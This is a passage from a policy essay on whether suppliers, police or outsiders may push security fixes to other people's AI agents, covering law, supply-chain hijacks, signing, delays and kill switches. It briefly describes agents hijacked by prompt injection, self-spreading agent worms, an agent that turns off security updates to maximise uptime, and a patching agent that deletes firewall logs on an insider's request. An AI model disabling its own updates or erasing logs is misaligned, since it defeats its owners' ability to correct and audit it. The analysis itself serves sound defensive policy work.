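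The amended rule, as published by the U.S. House of Representatives, lets one judge authorise officers to remotely search hacked computers in five or more districts and "seize or copy" information on them. It doesn't mention repairs.

Prosecutors have filled this gap by treating malware as something officers can seize. In the Cyclops Blink botnet case, they argued that the malware was both evidence of a crime and a tool for committing it, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Justice Department used the same rule in 2021 to seek permission to uninstall web shells from Exchange servers.

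Lawyers criticized that operation. Schwarz, in *The FBI's New Malware Eradication Service Is on Thin Legal Ice*, called its legal basis questionable. Lawfare quotes the legal scholar James Dempsey, who wrote that the government had "crossed a Rubicon" by entering the computers of people not suspected of any crime. The critics have a point about the rule's wording, but the government hadn't hidden its purpose. The U.S. Department of Justice, in *Ensuring Botnets Are Not Too Big to Investigate*, argued for the rule change partly as a way of "liberating a computer from a botnet".

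The same reasoning wouldn't easily cover a preventive fix. If an agent has a flaw but nobody has attacked it, there is no malware to seize, and its computer hasn't been "damaged without authorization", as the rule requires. This may help explain why police have removed malware but left owners to install the patches.

Officers must also make reasonable efforts to give the owner a copy of the warrant, though a court can let them wait, generally for up to 30 days. The owner may therefore learn of the repair only after it is done, but a judge will have examined the plan beforehand.

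### Suppliers' duties

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act comes close to writing advance permission into law. Where automatic security updates are appropriate, suppliers must turn them on by default and let users easily turn them off or postpone them. A supplier that pushed a fix to people who had opted out, as WordPress reportedly did in July 2026, would have difficulty reconciling that with the opt-out requirement.

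The Act doesn't require automatic updates for products whose users wouldn't reasonably expect them. Its examples include professional networks, especially critical ones, where an update could disrupt operations. The hospital's scheduling agent could well be exempt, in which case the Act would let the hospital decide when to install the fix. The supplier would still have to warn the hospital about the flaw and provide the fix without delay.

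Suppliers also have to separate security updates from new features where this is technically feasible. This would give the hospital less to test, but the two are hard to separate when the fix is a retrained model. In most cases, suppliers must handle flaws for at least five years, which should leave fewer abandoned programs for outsiders to repair.

The Act's main duties apply from 11 December 2027, according to Wikiwand's *Cyber Resilience Act*. They are aimed at products supplied commercially, so some may not apply to a free program that volunteers maintain.

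The EU's AI Act places a stronger duty to act on providers of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in sensitive areas such as recruitment. Under *Article 20*, a provider with reason to think that such a system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. The provider must also inform the organisations using the system, where applicable.

This duty isn't in force yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that on 27 July 2026 an amending law postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into other products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The duty of corrective action applies from the same dates, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 20*.

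The two laws could conflict, because a high-risk AI system may also have to meet the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements. Its owner might be entitled to turn off automatic security updates while its provider has a duty to correct the system. The provider could probably satisfy both laws by offering the fix and disabling the system only if the owner's refusal left the system non-compliant. The owner could then refuse the fix but might lose the use of the system, much as people who refuse compulsory vaccination face a penalty. But the provider can disable the system only if it controls part of it, such as a rented model. Article 20 doesn't authorise the provider to break into an owner's computer to repair a downloaded copy.

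### When another agent brings the fix

None of these laws deals neatly with a fix that one owner's agent passes to another's. The British offences apply only to a person who knows that the access or change is unauthorised. They also cover someone who causes an act to be done, so a person who deliberately releases a self-spreading fix could be guilty however many agents carry it. But if an agent passes on a fix that its owner has never heard of, the owner lacks the required knowledge, and nobody can prosecute the agent. The person whose agent was damaged might still sue for negligence if they could trace the fix to its source.

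The law is clearer about the agent that receives the fix. Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act, permission to change a computer has to come from a person who is responsible for it and entitled to decide whether to allow the change. An agent isn't such a person, so at most it can carry out a decision its owner has already made.

The EU duties to supply updates and correct faults fall on suppliers, not on a stranger whose agent offers a fix. But the EU's Cyber Resilience Act affects such fixes indirectly. Where the requirement applies, a product must protect its programs and configuration against changes "not authorised by the user". A supplier would struggle to meet that standard if its agent installed fixes from any stranger who made a persuasive case.

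## When a repair channel is hijacked or misused

The Cyber Resilience Act can oblige a supplier to send fixes, but attackers have repeatedly sent changes of their own through suppliers' channels. This possibility is the basis of an argument against any channel that bypasses owners:

1. A channel that can install a fix on many agents without their owners' decision can usually install other changes the same way.
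2. Whoever controls the channel therefore has power over every agent it reaches.
3. That power is worth more to an attacker when the channel reaches more agents, or agents that can do more.
4. So a channel becomes a more attractive target as its reach grows, and a successful attack on it does more harm.

CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers by accident, so someone who controlled its update channel could presumably have crashed them on purpose. The access each machine gives an attacker also matters. CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* (2020), a warning from the US cybersecurity agency, explains that customers often gave SolarWinds Orion, a network program, very wide privileges, which made it a valuable target. An AI agent that holds its owner's passwords is a valuable target for the same reason.

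Suppose an attacker would pay $10 to control one agent. A repair channel that reaches 100 agents is worth $1,000 to them, which hardly justifies a week's work. One that reaches a million agents is worth $10 million, enough to pay a skilled team for years.

A large supplier can afford better security than a small one, so its channel isn't necessarily easier to hijack. But its defences have to improve as its reach grows to keep the risk from rising. A channel can also be too limited to be worth much to an attacker. Someone who seizes a channel that can only disconnect a faulty tool can disrupt agents, but can't install a program on them as they could through an ordinary update channel.

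An outsider can seize a repair channel, an insider can abuse it, or its lawful holder can use it for purposes other than repair.

### Strangers

In June 2017, attackers used the update system of M.E.Doc, an accounting program popular with Ukrainian companies, to release a destructive worm called NotPetya. The worm spread through the networks of international companies with offices in Ukraine, so much of the harm fell on machines that M.E.Doc's update system had never reached. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers, and the White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion.

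The attack on the computer maker ASUS was much quieter. In March 2019 the security company Kaspersky disclosed that attackers had sent tampered updates to ASUS computers during the previous year. About 57,000 of Kaspersky's own customers had installed one, and the company estimated that more than a million people had. The attackers were targeting only about 600 specific machines.

In a similar case, Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a backdoor in updates to SolarWinds' Orion software, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by the US government's auditors. Customers could download the updates from late March to early June 2020. SolarWinds first estimated, based on downloads, that up to 18,000 customers might be vulnerable, and later that the attackers had hacked fewer than 100. These included nine federal agencies, according to a White House official whom GAO cites.

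In both cases the attackers ignored almost everyone they could have harmed. A wide channel still helps an attacker who wants only a few victims, because it is more likely to reach them. The attackers' goals, rather than good protection, spared the other recipients. As GAO points out, the SolarWinds attackers came to spy but could have done something far more destructive.

The case closest to AI agents involves Cline, an open-source agent for programmers. On 17 February 2026 an attacker used a compromised credential to publish a version of its command-line program that also installed OpenClaw. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) says that the maintainers published a clean version and withdrew the credential about eight hours later. The security researcher Adnan Khan had reported the underlying weakness on 1 January, but the maintainers didn't act until he made it public on 9 February. They then replaced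 their other publishing credentials, but when they tried to remove this one they deleted the wrong credential, so the exposed one still worked on 17 February.

The number of machines on which the attack installed OpenClaw is unknown and may be well below the 4,000 that many accounts report. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) gives that number in its headline, but its text counts downloads. Likhith's *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (2026) also reports about 4,000 downloads, while Cline gives no total. One machine can download a program several times, and automated systems that build and test software routinely do so.

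Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs told The Hacker News (2026) that the overall impact was low because the installation didn't start OpenClaw's background service. His assessment fits the evidence better than that of Likhith, from the security company StepSecurity, who warned that the service would give an attacker lasting access. Cline's users were still fortunate, because the stranger could have used the same credential to deliver a harmful program instead of a legitimate one.

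### Insiders

An insider already has the access that an outsider would have to steal. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's standing instructions without authorisation and bypassed its review process.

People noticed that change within hours because it was so strange, but a subtler one could last much longer. If an insider added a sentence that made agents slightly prefer one brand of office paper, most owners would never suspect anything.

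An attacker can also earn a trusted role in a project and then misuse it. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent about two years helping to maintain xz Utils, a compression program found on most Linux systems, before adding a backdoor to it. A Microsoft engineer discovered the backdoor in March 2024 while investigating why some logins had become slow. By then the tampered version had reached only a few test editions of Linux.

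### The lawful holder's other purposes

In October 2024, WordPress.org replaced the Advanced Custom Fields plugin through a channel it was entitled to run, which makes this case harder to judge. The *Order re Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) sets out both sides' sworn accounts.

Matt Mullenweg co-founded WordPress, owns the WordPress.org domain and runs the site. He also heads Automattic, which competes with the hosting company WP Engine. In September 2024 Automattic asked WP Engine for 8% of its revenue, in money or staff time, under a trademark licence. WP Engine refused, and Mullenweg cut off its access to WordPress.org.

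WP Engine owned the plugin Advanced Custom Fields, which ran on more than two million sites. On 4 October Automattic notified WP Engine of a security flaw in it. WP Engine had a fix ready on 7 October but could no longer upload it, so it sent the fix to an Automattic employee, who uploaded it. Five days later WordPress.org replaced the plugin with its own version, Secure Custom Fields. Sites with automatic updates turned on switched to it without any action by their owners. Other site owners saw an update prompt that still named WP Engine as the author, according to WP Engine's technology chief.

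WordPress.org's announcement, *Secure Custom Fields* (2024), gives a security reason for the change and describes the update as "as minimal as possible". It also blames WP Engine's "legal attacks" for the situation. Mullenweg told the court that WP Engine's fix was incomplete and that site owners who wanted the original plugin could still get it directly from WP Engine.

WP Engine's technology chief called the flaw minor and said the company had heard nothing more about it after sending the fix. The plugin's team, Advanced Custom Fields (2024), accused Mullenweg of "maliciously" updating millions of installations with code the team had neither approved nor trusted.

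The two accounts are partly compatible, since the first fix may have been incomplete. But WordPress.org announced that it had also removed the links through which WP Engine sold its paid version, and closing a security hole doesn't normally require that. Even if the security reason was sincere, the update served one side of a commercial dispute. Site owners had agreed to receive updates to WP Engine's plugin, and few could have expected an update to replace its supplier.

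In December 2024 the judge ordered the defendants to return the plugin's listing and barred them from using automatic updates to alter WP Engine's plugins without the consent of WP Engine or its users. WordPress.org could still protect its site, but only under the policies it had on 20 September, before it cut WP Engine off.

That order was provisional, and Automattic said it looked forward to winning at trial, according to Search Engine Journal. Montti (2026) reports in *Automattic & Matt Mullenweg Fail To Dismiss WP Engine Antitrust Claims* that in September 2026 Automattic failed to get WP Engine's antitrust claims dismissed but won on seven other points. Whether the replacement was lawful is therefore still undecided.

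### Signatures, shared keys and logs

Engineers have four main safeguards for an update channel, and each works better against some of these failures than others.

| Safeguard | A stranger seizes the channel | An insider abuses it | The lawful holder misuses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Stops anyone who can't get a file signed | Little help if the insider can get files signed | No help |
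| Several independent keyholders | Stops anyone who controls too few of them | Stops an insider acting alone | Helps only if some keyholders are outsiders |
| Public log of every update | Speeds up discovery | Speeds up discovery | Leaves evidence for owners and courts |
| Waiting period | Helps if someone spots the problem in time | Helps if someone spots the problem in time | Gives owners time to object |

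A digital signature is a code that the supplier computes from a file using a secret key. Anyone can check it with the matching public key, and the check fails if the file has changed at all. The abandoned Popcorn Time updater didn't check signatures. Such a check would have kept out both criminals and Eye Security.

SolarWinds signed its updates, but the attackers inserted their code before the signing, while the company's automated system was turning source code (the text programmers write) into a finished program. CISA confirms that the tampered file carried a genuine SolarWinds signature. A customer who checked the signature would have learned that the file came from SolarWinds and that nobody had altered it since it was signed, but not whether SolarWinds knew what it had signed. Reading the stored source code wouldn't have revealed the tampering either, because the attackers had left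 it unchanged.

Earlier Cline releases carried a signed record linking each one to its source code and the system that built it, but the attacker's release had none, according to Likhith. Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* explains that the attacker's credential apparently bypassed the process that creates the record. Users' computers installed the release anyway. Such a record prevents an attack only if the receiving machine rejects any update that lacks it.

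Requiring several keyholders to sign each update makes it much harder to hijack the channel with stolen keys. Suppose a thief has a 5% chance of stealing any one key. If one key is enough to approve an update, the risk is 5%. If an update needs signatures from three of five keyholders, the risk falls to about 0.12%, assuming the thefts are independent.

That condition is hard to meet. If five SolarWinds employees had signed the output of the same build system, they would all have approved the same tampered file. SolarWinds has since begun building its software in three separate environments, with different credentials for each, and comparing the results. This is a better safeguard than adding two more signatures to an unchecked file, because an attacker now has to make the same change in all three environments without being noticed.

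Requiring outside keyholders to sign updates could also restrain someone who lawfully controls a repair channel. If WordPress sites had accepted updates to Advanced Custom Fields only with WP Engine's signature, WordPress.org couldn't have replaced the plugin through an update. But it also couldn't have pushed an urgent fix if WP Engine had refused to sign or gone out of business. If a repair needs three signatures out of five, any three keyholders can block it by refusing to sign or being unavailable.

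A public log is a permanent list of every update a supplier has released. If agents refuse anything that isn't on it, an attacker can't secretly send one victim a special version. A log wouldn't have stopped the tampered Orion files from reaching customers' machines, because they would have appeared on it as normal releases. But a log does make attacks easier to investigate. After the February attack, Cline checked its previous eight weeks of releases against its records and found no other unauthorised release.

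Logs also reveal more about some parts of an AI agent than others. Anyone can read a new line in an agent's default instructions and ask why it is there. A log can show that the supplier has replaced a model, but reading the new model's billions of numbers won't reveal what it will do.

### Waiting before installing

A waiting period gives other people time to find problems in an update. StepSecurity's monitoring system flagged the bad Cline release 14 minutes after publication, and the maintainers withdrew it within eight hours, so an owner who waited two days would have avoided it. Likhith recommends a two-day wait, arguing that people detect most attacks of this kind within 24 hours. Likhith offers no data for this claim, and StepSecurity sells a tool that enforces such a wait, but the Cline release was detected within that time.

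A short delay before installing updates would have failed against the SolarWinds attack. The malicious code did nothing for about two weeks after installation, and a security company found the first evidence of the campaign only in November 2020. An owner who relied on waiting alone would have had to wait more than seven months to avoid the malicious update. Delay also works only if someone examines the update in the meantime. Otherwise, every owner still installs the bad update, just later.

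Waiting to install a fix leaves a known flaw open. Suppose one update in 10,000 is malicious and a two-day wait catches nine in ten of those. Waiting then spares the owner a risk of 0.009%. If the update closes a flaw that attackers are using against 0.1% of unrepaired agents each day, the same two days add a risk of about 0.2%, more than 20 times as large. This example uses invented figures and assumes both kinds of break-in are equally harmful, but it illustrates why one waiting period can't suit every update. An owner should install a fix for a flaw under attack quickly, and can wait longer to install a new feature.

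*Daily Automatic Updates, Safely* (Love, 2026) recommends, roughly, that people who run their own servers have their systems check for updates every day but wait until a new version is a week old before installing it, unless it fixes a publicly listed flaw. Each update would also have to pass tests, and the system would restore the old version if the new one failed.

The exception for urgent fixes is a weakness, because an attacker would want to label a malicious update urgent. It is safer to rely on an outside list of known flaws, as Love does, than on the supplier's own label. Even then, an attacker could hide a malicious change in a release that also repairs a listed flaw.

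Love hopes that machines around the world will eventually install such fixes within minutes. That would shorten owners' exposure to known flaws, but it would also leave little time to spot a hijacked update. Flagging the Cline release took only 14 minutes, but even that might have been too slow if machines had been installing updates this quickly.

### The danger of refusing every update

There is a good reason not to turn off all updates in response to these cases. Once a flaw is public, any attacker can use it against every unrepaired copy, whereas a hijacker must first gain control of a particular supplier's channel. CISA evidently still favoured updating after the SolarWinds attack, as it advised organisations that rebuilt their Orion systems to install all later updates within 48 hours of release.

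The reply is correct, and it refutes any version of the argument that implies owners should install nothing. OpenClaw owners who ignored the January 2026 fix because they feared a hijacked update would have left a serious and well-known flaw in place to avoid an unlikely attack.

But the reply falls well short of justifying a right to bypass owners. An owner can accept updates and still choose their source, delay non-urgent ones and refuse any that look wrong. WP Engine could tell people how to get its original plugin back because they were still free to install it. If updates are forced, owners lose that last defence when the channel is hijacked.

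The need for updates also doesn't justify adding more channels. Most agents have a supplier that can change them, so their owners already bear the risk that someone will hijack that supplier. A second channel, through which an outsider could push repairs, would give attackers another target. If each channel has a 1% chance of being hijacked in a given year, an agent with three channels faces a risk of about 3%. An extra channel is worth having only if it delivers important fixes that the supplier can't or won't.

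### When every recipient is part of the channel

A self-spreading fix is the hardest kind to protect, because every agent that receives it passes it on. A supplier with a million customers has to guard one build system and a few keys, whereas a fix that spreads through a million agents passes through a million machines, some of whose owners will be careless.

Suppose each agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of already being under an attacker's control, independently of the others. A group of 1,000 agents has a 63% chance of containing at least one compromised agent, and a group of 10,000 almost certainly contains one. If agents accept whatever their neighbours send, a single compromised agent can replace the fix with something else, and the others will spread the replacement.

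Hijacked agents can also exploit the trust people place in their owners. In *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that* (March 2026), Lemmer-Webber predicted that such a worm would spread from project to project using the credentials it found on each victim's machine. The next recipient would then see a message from a colleague's account. Agents that refuse all self-spreading instructions would be harder to fool.

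A supplier's signature stops a hijacked neighbour from altering the fix. But the neighbour can still withhold it, or pass on an older signed version that contains a known flaw, unless agents also check which version is newest. The supplier's key is again a single target, as valuable as in an ordinary update channel.

Signatures don't work if agents pass the fix on in their own words, because a signature covers one exact text and a rephrased version is a new text that nobody has signed. A fix that spreads by persuasion, as some immunity did in the "mind virus" experiments, may therefore have no fixed text to check.

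The other safeguards also work better when a central supplier distributes the fix than when agents pass it along. If the number of repaired agents doubles at each step and each agent waits two days before passing the fix on, reaching a million agents takes about 40 days. A supplier that imposed the same two-day wait could reach them all on the third day. Agents could instead count the two days from a signed release date, or look the fix up in a public log. But each agent would then need a trustworthy connection to a central source, and could download the fix from there.

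A central channel also lets defenders act quickly once they discover a hijacking. Cline withdrew the bad release, and within days of the SolarWinds disclosure several companies had jointly taken over the web address that the malicious code contacted for instructions. Neither step repaired machines that attackers had already broken into, but both limited further harm. Nobody could recall a hijacked self-spreading fix or a faulty repair worm that way.

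## Limits that could make a pushed fix acceptable

Someone can try to protect other people from an unrepaired agent in several ways without changing it. The table lists five responses, ordered by how much they alter the owner's agent. A credential here is a password or digital key that lets the agent use an account.

| Response | What changes for the owner | Who can usually do it | Main weakness |
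|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the owner | Nothing, until the owner acts | Supplier, hosting company or police | Many owners never read the warning |
| Refuse the agent's connections | The agent runs, but some services won't deal with it | Each service the agent contacts | The agent can still reach everyone else |
| Withdraw a credential or a dangerous add-on | The agent loses one account or ability | Whoever issued the credential or supplies the add-on | Legitimate work may depend on it |
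| Stop the agent | All its work ends until someone restarts it | Hosting company, or the provider of a rented model | Safe and urgent tasks end too |
| Change the agent | It keeps working, but differently | A supplier with an update channel, or an intruder | Something may rely on the old behaviour |

### Responses that leave the agent alone

A warning leaves the decision with the owner, so there is rarely a good reason to skip it. Warnings work better with a deadline. A hosting company might write that it will disconnect the agent on Friday unless the owner updates it, which gives an attentive owner time to object. The drawback is that attackers can also use that time to exploit the flaw.

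Refusing connections from unrepaired agents puts pressure on their owners to install the fix, much as schools put pressure on parents by turning away unvaccinated pupils. But unrepaired agents are hard to recognise, because a program can report any version number. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a guide by Australia's cyber security agency (ASD's ACSC) and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, recommends two tools that would help. One is a registry of trusted agents, so that systems can turn away any agent that isn't on it. The other is attestation, in which an agent proves cryptographically that it is running the expected, unmodified code.

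Both tools work best inside one organisation, which can list its own agents. Between agents with different owners, attestation could also shut out an owner who had repaired the program by hand, because that code has been modified too. Refusal protects only those who refuse, so an agent that a bank turns away can still send fraudulent messages to its owner's customers.

Withdrawing a credential is more precise. If attackers are abusing agents' access to email, the email provider can cancel the keys it issued to those agents without accessing anyone's computer. An add-on's supplier can do much the same if the add-on runs on the supplier's servers. If owners have installed their own copies, the supplier can stop offering the add-on to new users but can't disable existing copies without a channel into each agent.

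ASD's ACSC and its partners also recommend withdrawing access automatically, through credentials that expire when a job is complete and rules that cut an agent's permissions as soon as it behaves unexpectedly. Expiry would be especially useful for abandoned agents. If owners had to renew an agent's access to their email every 90 days, a forgotten agent would lose that access without anyone having to override its owner. But a busy owner who overlooked a renewal reminder would lose the agent's help for a while.

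These milder responses can backfire. According to TechTarget, the US agency CISA has listed blocking an attacker's infrastructure too early and resetting credentials too early among the common mistakes organisations make after a break-in. The likely reason is that the attacker notices and switches to another way in before defenders know how far the intrusion has gone. This is a serious concern when attackers already control an agent, but much less so when the agent merely has a flaw.

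### Stopping an agent or changing it

The main reason to think stopping an agent needs less justification than changing it is that a stopped agent keeps its owner's instructions, tools and memory. The owner will also usually notice a stopped agent sooner than a change in behaviour. Whoever stops the agent doesn't have to read its instructions or understand its work. A stopped agent also takes no new actions, whereas a badly changed one might start paying the wrong invoices in its owner's name.

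Owners can also plan for an agent that stops, but not for every change somebody else might make to it. They already have to expect interruptions from power cuts and provider outages. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that a forced shutdown could disrupt daily operations and advises organisations to plan for one.

Suppose a home-care service uses an agent to read messages from elderly clients at night and phone the nurse on duty when a client reports a fall. Attackers have begun to exploit a flaw in the program that lets them trick the agent into sending them clients' addresses. If the hosting company stops the agent overnight, nobody will read the message from a client who falls after that. A fix that blocks the agent from sending out addresses would change the program, but the agent would still phone the nurse.

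In this case the change is milder than the stop. A sudden stop can also interrupt an agent halfway through a task, for example after it cancels a delivery but before it orders the replacement.

Some industries rely on kill switches. In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, of Georgetown University's technology policy centre CSET, and five co-authors point to the safety systems that halt refineries and chemical plants in hazardous conditions. Engineers design each such system for a particular plant and can work out beforehand how to shut that plant down safely. But someone who sends one stop order to thousands of agents doesn't know which of them can safely stop.

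Better design could reduce the conflict. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that agents stop and call in a person when they are uncertain, and that they keep some functions running when others fail. The care service's agent could then stop handling addresses, keep passing messages to the nurse and report that something was wrong. The supplier would have to build this before the emergency, and the owner would have to say which functions must keep running.

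Stopping an agent seems better than changing it when the sender knows little about the agent and has no sign that anyone's safety depends on it. When someone's safety does depend on the agent, a small, well-tested change is easier to justify than a stop.

### Who can order a stop

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, describes how the company contains its models from training to public release. One safeguard is a central stop system for research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system tracks every research job that uses one of the company's models and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

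According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), the system checks whether a job still has permission to run each time it asks a model for more output, and refuses the request if someone has ordered a stop. The 35 seconds come from temporarily stored permissions, which take time to refresh. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the system refuses every request until the service returns.

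Refusing everything is a sensible default for a company's own research, since a false alarm only wastes working time. The same default would be dangerous for agents with thousands of owners. A fault in the switch could stop all of them at once, much as CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed Windows computers, and an attacker could do the same by taking the switch offline.

OpenAI can give such an order because it runs the research jobs and is responsible for them. No independent owner has that authority over another owner's agents. A provider of rented models has some authority over its customers' agents under their contracts. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI says it can also take customer-facing deployments offline. That would stop an agent that depends on OpenAI's servers, but not one running a downloaded open-weight model. CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch, announced in November 2026, gives security teams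 control over access to AI models, but it too depends on an organisation having authority over the systems.

Having the authority to stop a system doesn't guarantee that it will stop, either. Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, reports that OpenAI built its new system after an earlier alert didn't trigger the expected halt. If one company can fail to stop its own machines, a chain of suppliers, hosts and owners is likely to fail more often.

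*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices. It recommends that organisations build ways to "rapidly block, contain, or terminate agent activity" and check that containment works before letting an agent resume. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though the agencies say they may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents.

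These practices mainly concern agents that do something nobody instructed them to do. A footnote counts actions caused by prompt injection as instructed, so an agent that an attacker has hijacked this way falls largely outside the main definition. The guide from ASD's ACSC covers hijacked agents in detail, but it is written for developers, vendors and operators. Both documents help an organisation stop agents it is responsible for, but neither covers when an outsider should stop someone else's agent.

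This gap matters to anyone whom another person's agent harms. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the American guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. That is a little harsh, because the practices include coordinating with affected parties and setting up a channel through which outsiders can report incidents. But a victim who uses the channel can't make the operator act. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users as future work. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the agencies' term for AI.)

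A bill in the US Congress would create something closer to a stop order from outside. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other senior officials, could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm.

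Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reports that the bill's trigger would be a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model carries out a risky action that its developer didn't intend. An agent with an unrepaired flaw hasn't yet taken such an action, so the bill would be a poor basis for preventive fixes. Like OpenAI's own controls, it also wouldn't reach downloaded open-weight models. The bill had not become law by late November 2026, when *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported that Lieu wanted it passed in the last weeks of the outgoing Congress.

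### Conditions for a push, and what they cost

If milder responses fail, a supplier or public authority may want to push a change to owners who haven't agreed to it. Nine conditions could limit that power, but each has a drawback.

Pushed fixes could be limited to cases of **severe and present danger**, since otherwise a supplier could treat every flaw as an emergency. But if the supplier has to wait for confirmed attacks, the first victims will be harmed before it can push a fix. The time available to respond is also getting shorter. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports on new defensive guidance issued as AI-driven attacks become more common. A reasonable compromise is to allow a push once an independent body has confirmed that an attack works, even if nobody has used it yet. This also prevents the supplier from deciding alone what counts as an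 emergency.

**No gentler means.** Feldgoise and colleagues advise officials to look for the least disruptive measure that will halt an incident, and warn that broader measures may do more collateral damage. Trying every milder response first could take days that owners don't have. The sender could instead write down why each would fail or come too late, which takes an hour or so and gives a court or reviewer something to check afterwards.

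**A named and accountable sender.** An owner whose agent breaks needs to know who changed it and how to reach them. This accountability is hardest on volunteers who maintain free programs, and some might send no fix rather than take responsibility for one. A foundation or hosting company could act as the sender on their behalf. Publishing the sender's name also helps criminals impersonate the sender, so owners need a way to check that a message is genuine.

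**Advance permission or legal authority.** Permission in a contract is easy to obtain, but owners often don't read the terms. A court order is better evidence that someone has weighed the owner's interests, but it takes time and may have no force abroad. Either kind of authority should be narrow. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe an agent with broad access that installs patches on a company's devices. When a malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", it does both because its permissions allow it. An owner could limit this danger by agreeing in advance to emergency fixes that disconnect a tool, but not to any that delete records or edit stored instructions.

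A **staged rollout** leaves the agents still waiting for the fix open to attack. The first group to receive it also has to resemble the rest. If that group consists of the supplier's own staff, it may not include anyone whose agent runs a night-time care line.

**Rollback.** ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend keeping earlier versions so that an operator can return an agent to behaviour known to be good. But the version from before a security fix still contains the flaw. An owner who restores it needs other protection, such as a block on the vulnerable function, until a better fix arrives.

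**Notice.** Telling owners before a push lets them object or prepare, but it may also tell attackers where to look. The sender can reduce this risk by announcing when the change will come and which functions it affects, without describing the flaw. After the push there is much less reason for secrecy, and the owner should learn exactly what changed and how to undo it. The notice has to reach a person, because an agent may resist for its own reasons, and its resistance should not be taken as the owner's refusal. The allied agencies warn, for example, that an agent tasked with maximising uptime might turn off security updates to avoid restarts.

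**Expiry.** A temporary block could end after 14 days unless the owner chooses to keep it, and a legal power to push fixes could end with the emergency that justified it. This prevents exceptional measures from becoming permanent by default. Expiry suits blocks and powers better than patches, because removing a patch would reopen the flaw. When a block expires, an owner who hasn't been paying attention will also be exposed again.

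**Compensation.** A sender that has to pay for any damage its fix causes has a strong reason to test the fix first. It also has a reason not to send the fix at all, since the people it would protect are mostly strangers who pay it nothing. A public fund or a levy on suppliers could share the cost, but someone would still have to decide whether the fix caused each failure. Money is also a poor remedy for some harms, such as a client lying on the floor all night.

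The conditions about danger, milder alternatives and authority matter most, because they determine whether anyone should push a fix at all. The others mainly reduce the harm a pushed fix could do. A supplier with an ordinary update channel could meet all nine conditions, but doing so would be expensive.

### Where self-spreading fixes fall short

A self-spreading fix can meet some of these conditions in principle. It may address a real danger, and its author may sign it and give it an expiry date. Each copy can leave a message for the owner, as Wifatch did on household devices.

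A fix that spreads by itself can't be rolled out in stages, because its author doesn't choose which agents get it next and can't stop the copies when the first complaints arrive. It also can't be reliably rolled back because, as Bontchev points out, it is difficult to find every copy.

Advance notice and compensation both require a list of the people affected, which the fix's author doesn't have. An owner in another country might lose a week's work and never learn whom to ask for compensation, and the author couldn't estimate the total compensation before releasing the fix. Getting legal authority is nearly as difficult, since the copies may cross borders.

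The fix's author could meet more of the conditions by making every copy wait for approval from a central server, but the fix would then go through an ordinary central channel. If it went only to owners who had agreed beforehand, it would be an automatic update.

### A comparison with invented numbers

Suppose 10,000 owners run the same agent program, and 3,000 of them haven't installed a fix. Over the next month there is a 5% chance of an attack that hits half of the unrepaired agents and costs $2,000 for each. Leaving them alone therefore costs, on average:

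5% × 1,500 × $2,000 = $150,000

The supplier could push the fix to all 3,000 at once. Suppose the fix has a 1% chance of disabling each agent that receives it, at a cost of $5,000:

3,000 × 1% × $5,000 = $150,000

So far the two choices are equal. But the push needs a channel that can reach all 10,000 agents, and there is a 0.1% chance that someone hijacks it and does $2,000 of damage to each:

0.1% × 10,000 × $2,000 = $20,000

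The push now costs $170,000, which makes it slightly worse than doing nothing. But if the supplier already runs this channel for ordinary updates, owners bear the risk of hijacking either way. The $20,000 then no longer affects the comparison, and the choices are equal again.

A staged rollout makes a much larger difference. If the supplier sends the fix to 300 agents first, about three of them will fail. If the supplier notices the failures, pauses the rollout, corrects the fault and then updates the other 2,700 agents without breaking any, breakage costs $15,000 instead of $150,000. The total cost, including hijacking, falls to $35,000.

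That figure assumes an instant correction. If the correction takes three days, and the attack is equally likely on any day of a 30-day month, there is a 0.5% chance that the attack comes while the 2,700 agents are waiting. It would hit 1,350 of them, so the delay adds $13,500. The table compares the results.

| Choice | Attacks | Breakage | Hijacking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the 3,000 agents unrepaired | $150,000 | $0 | $0 | $150,000 |
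| Push to all 3,000 at once | $0 | $150,000 | $20,000 | $170,000 |
| Push in stages, with an instant correction | $0 | $15,000 | $20,000 | $35,000 |
| Push in stages, with a three-day correction | $13,500 | $15,000 | $20,000 | $48,500 |
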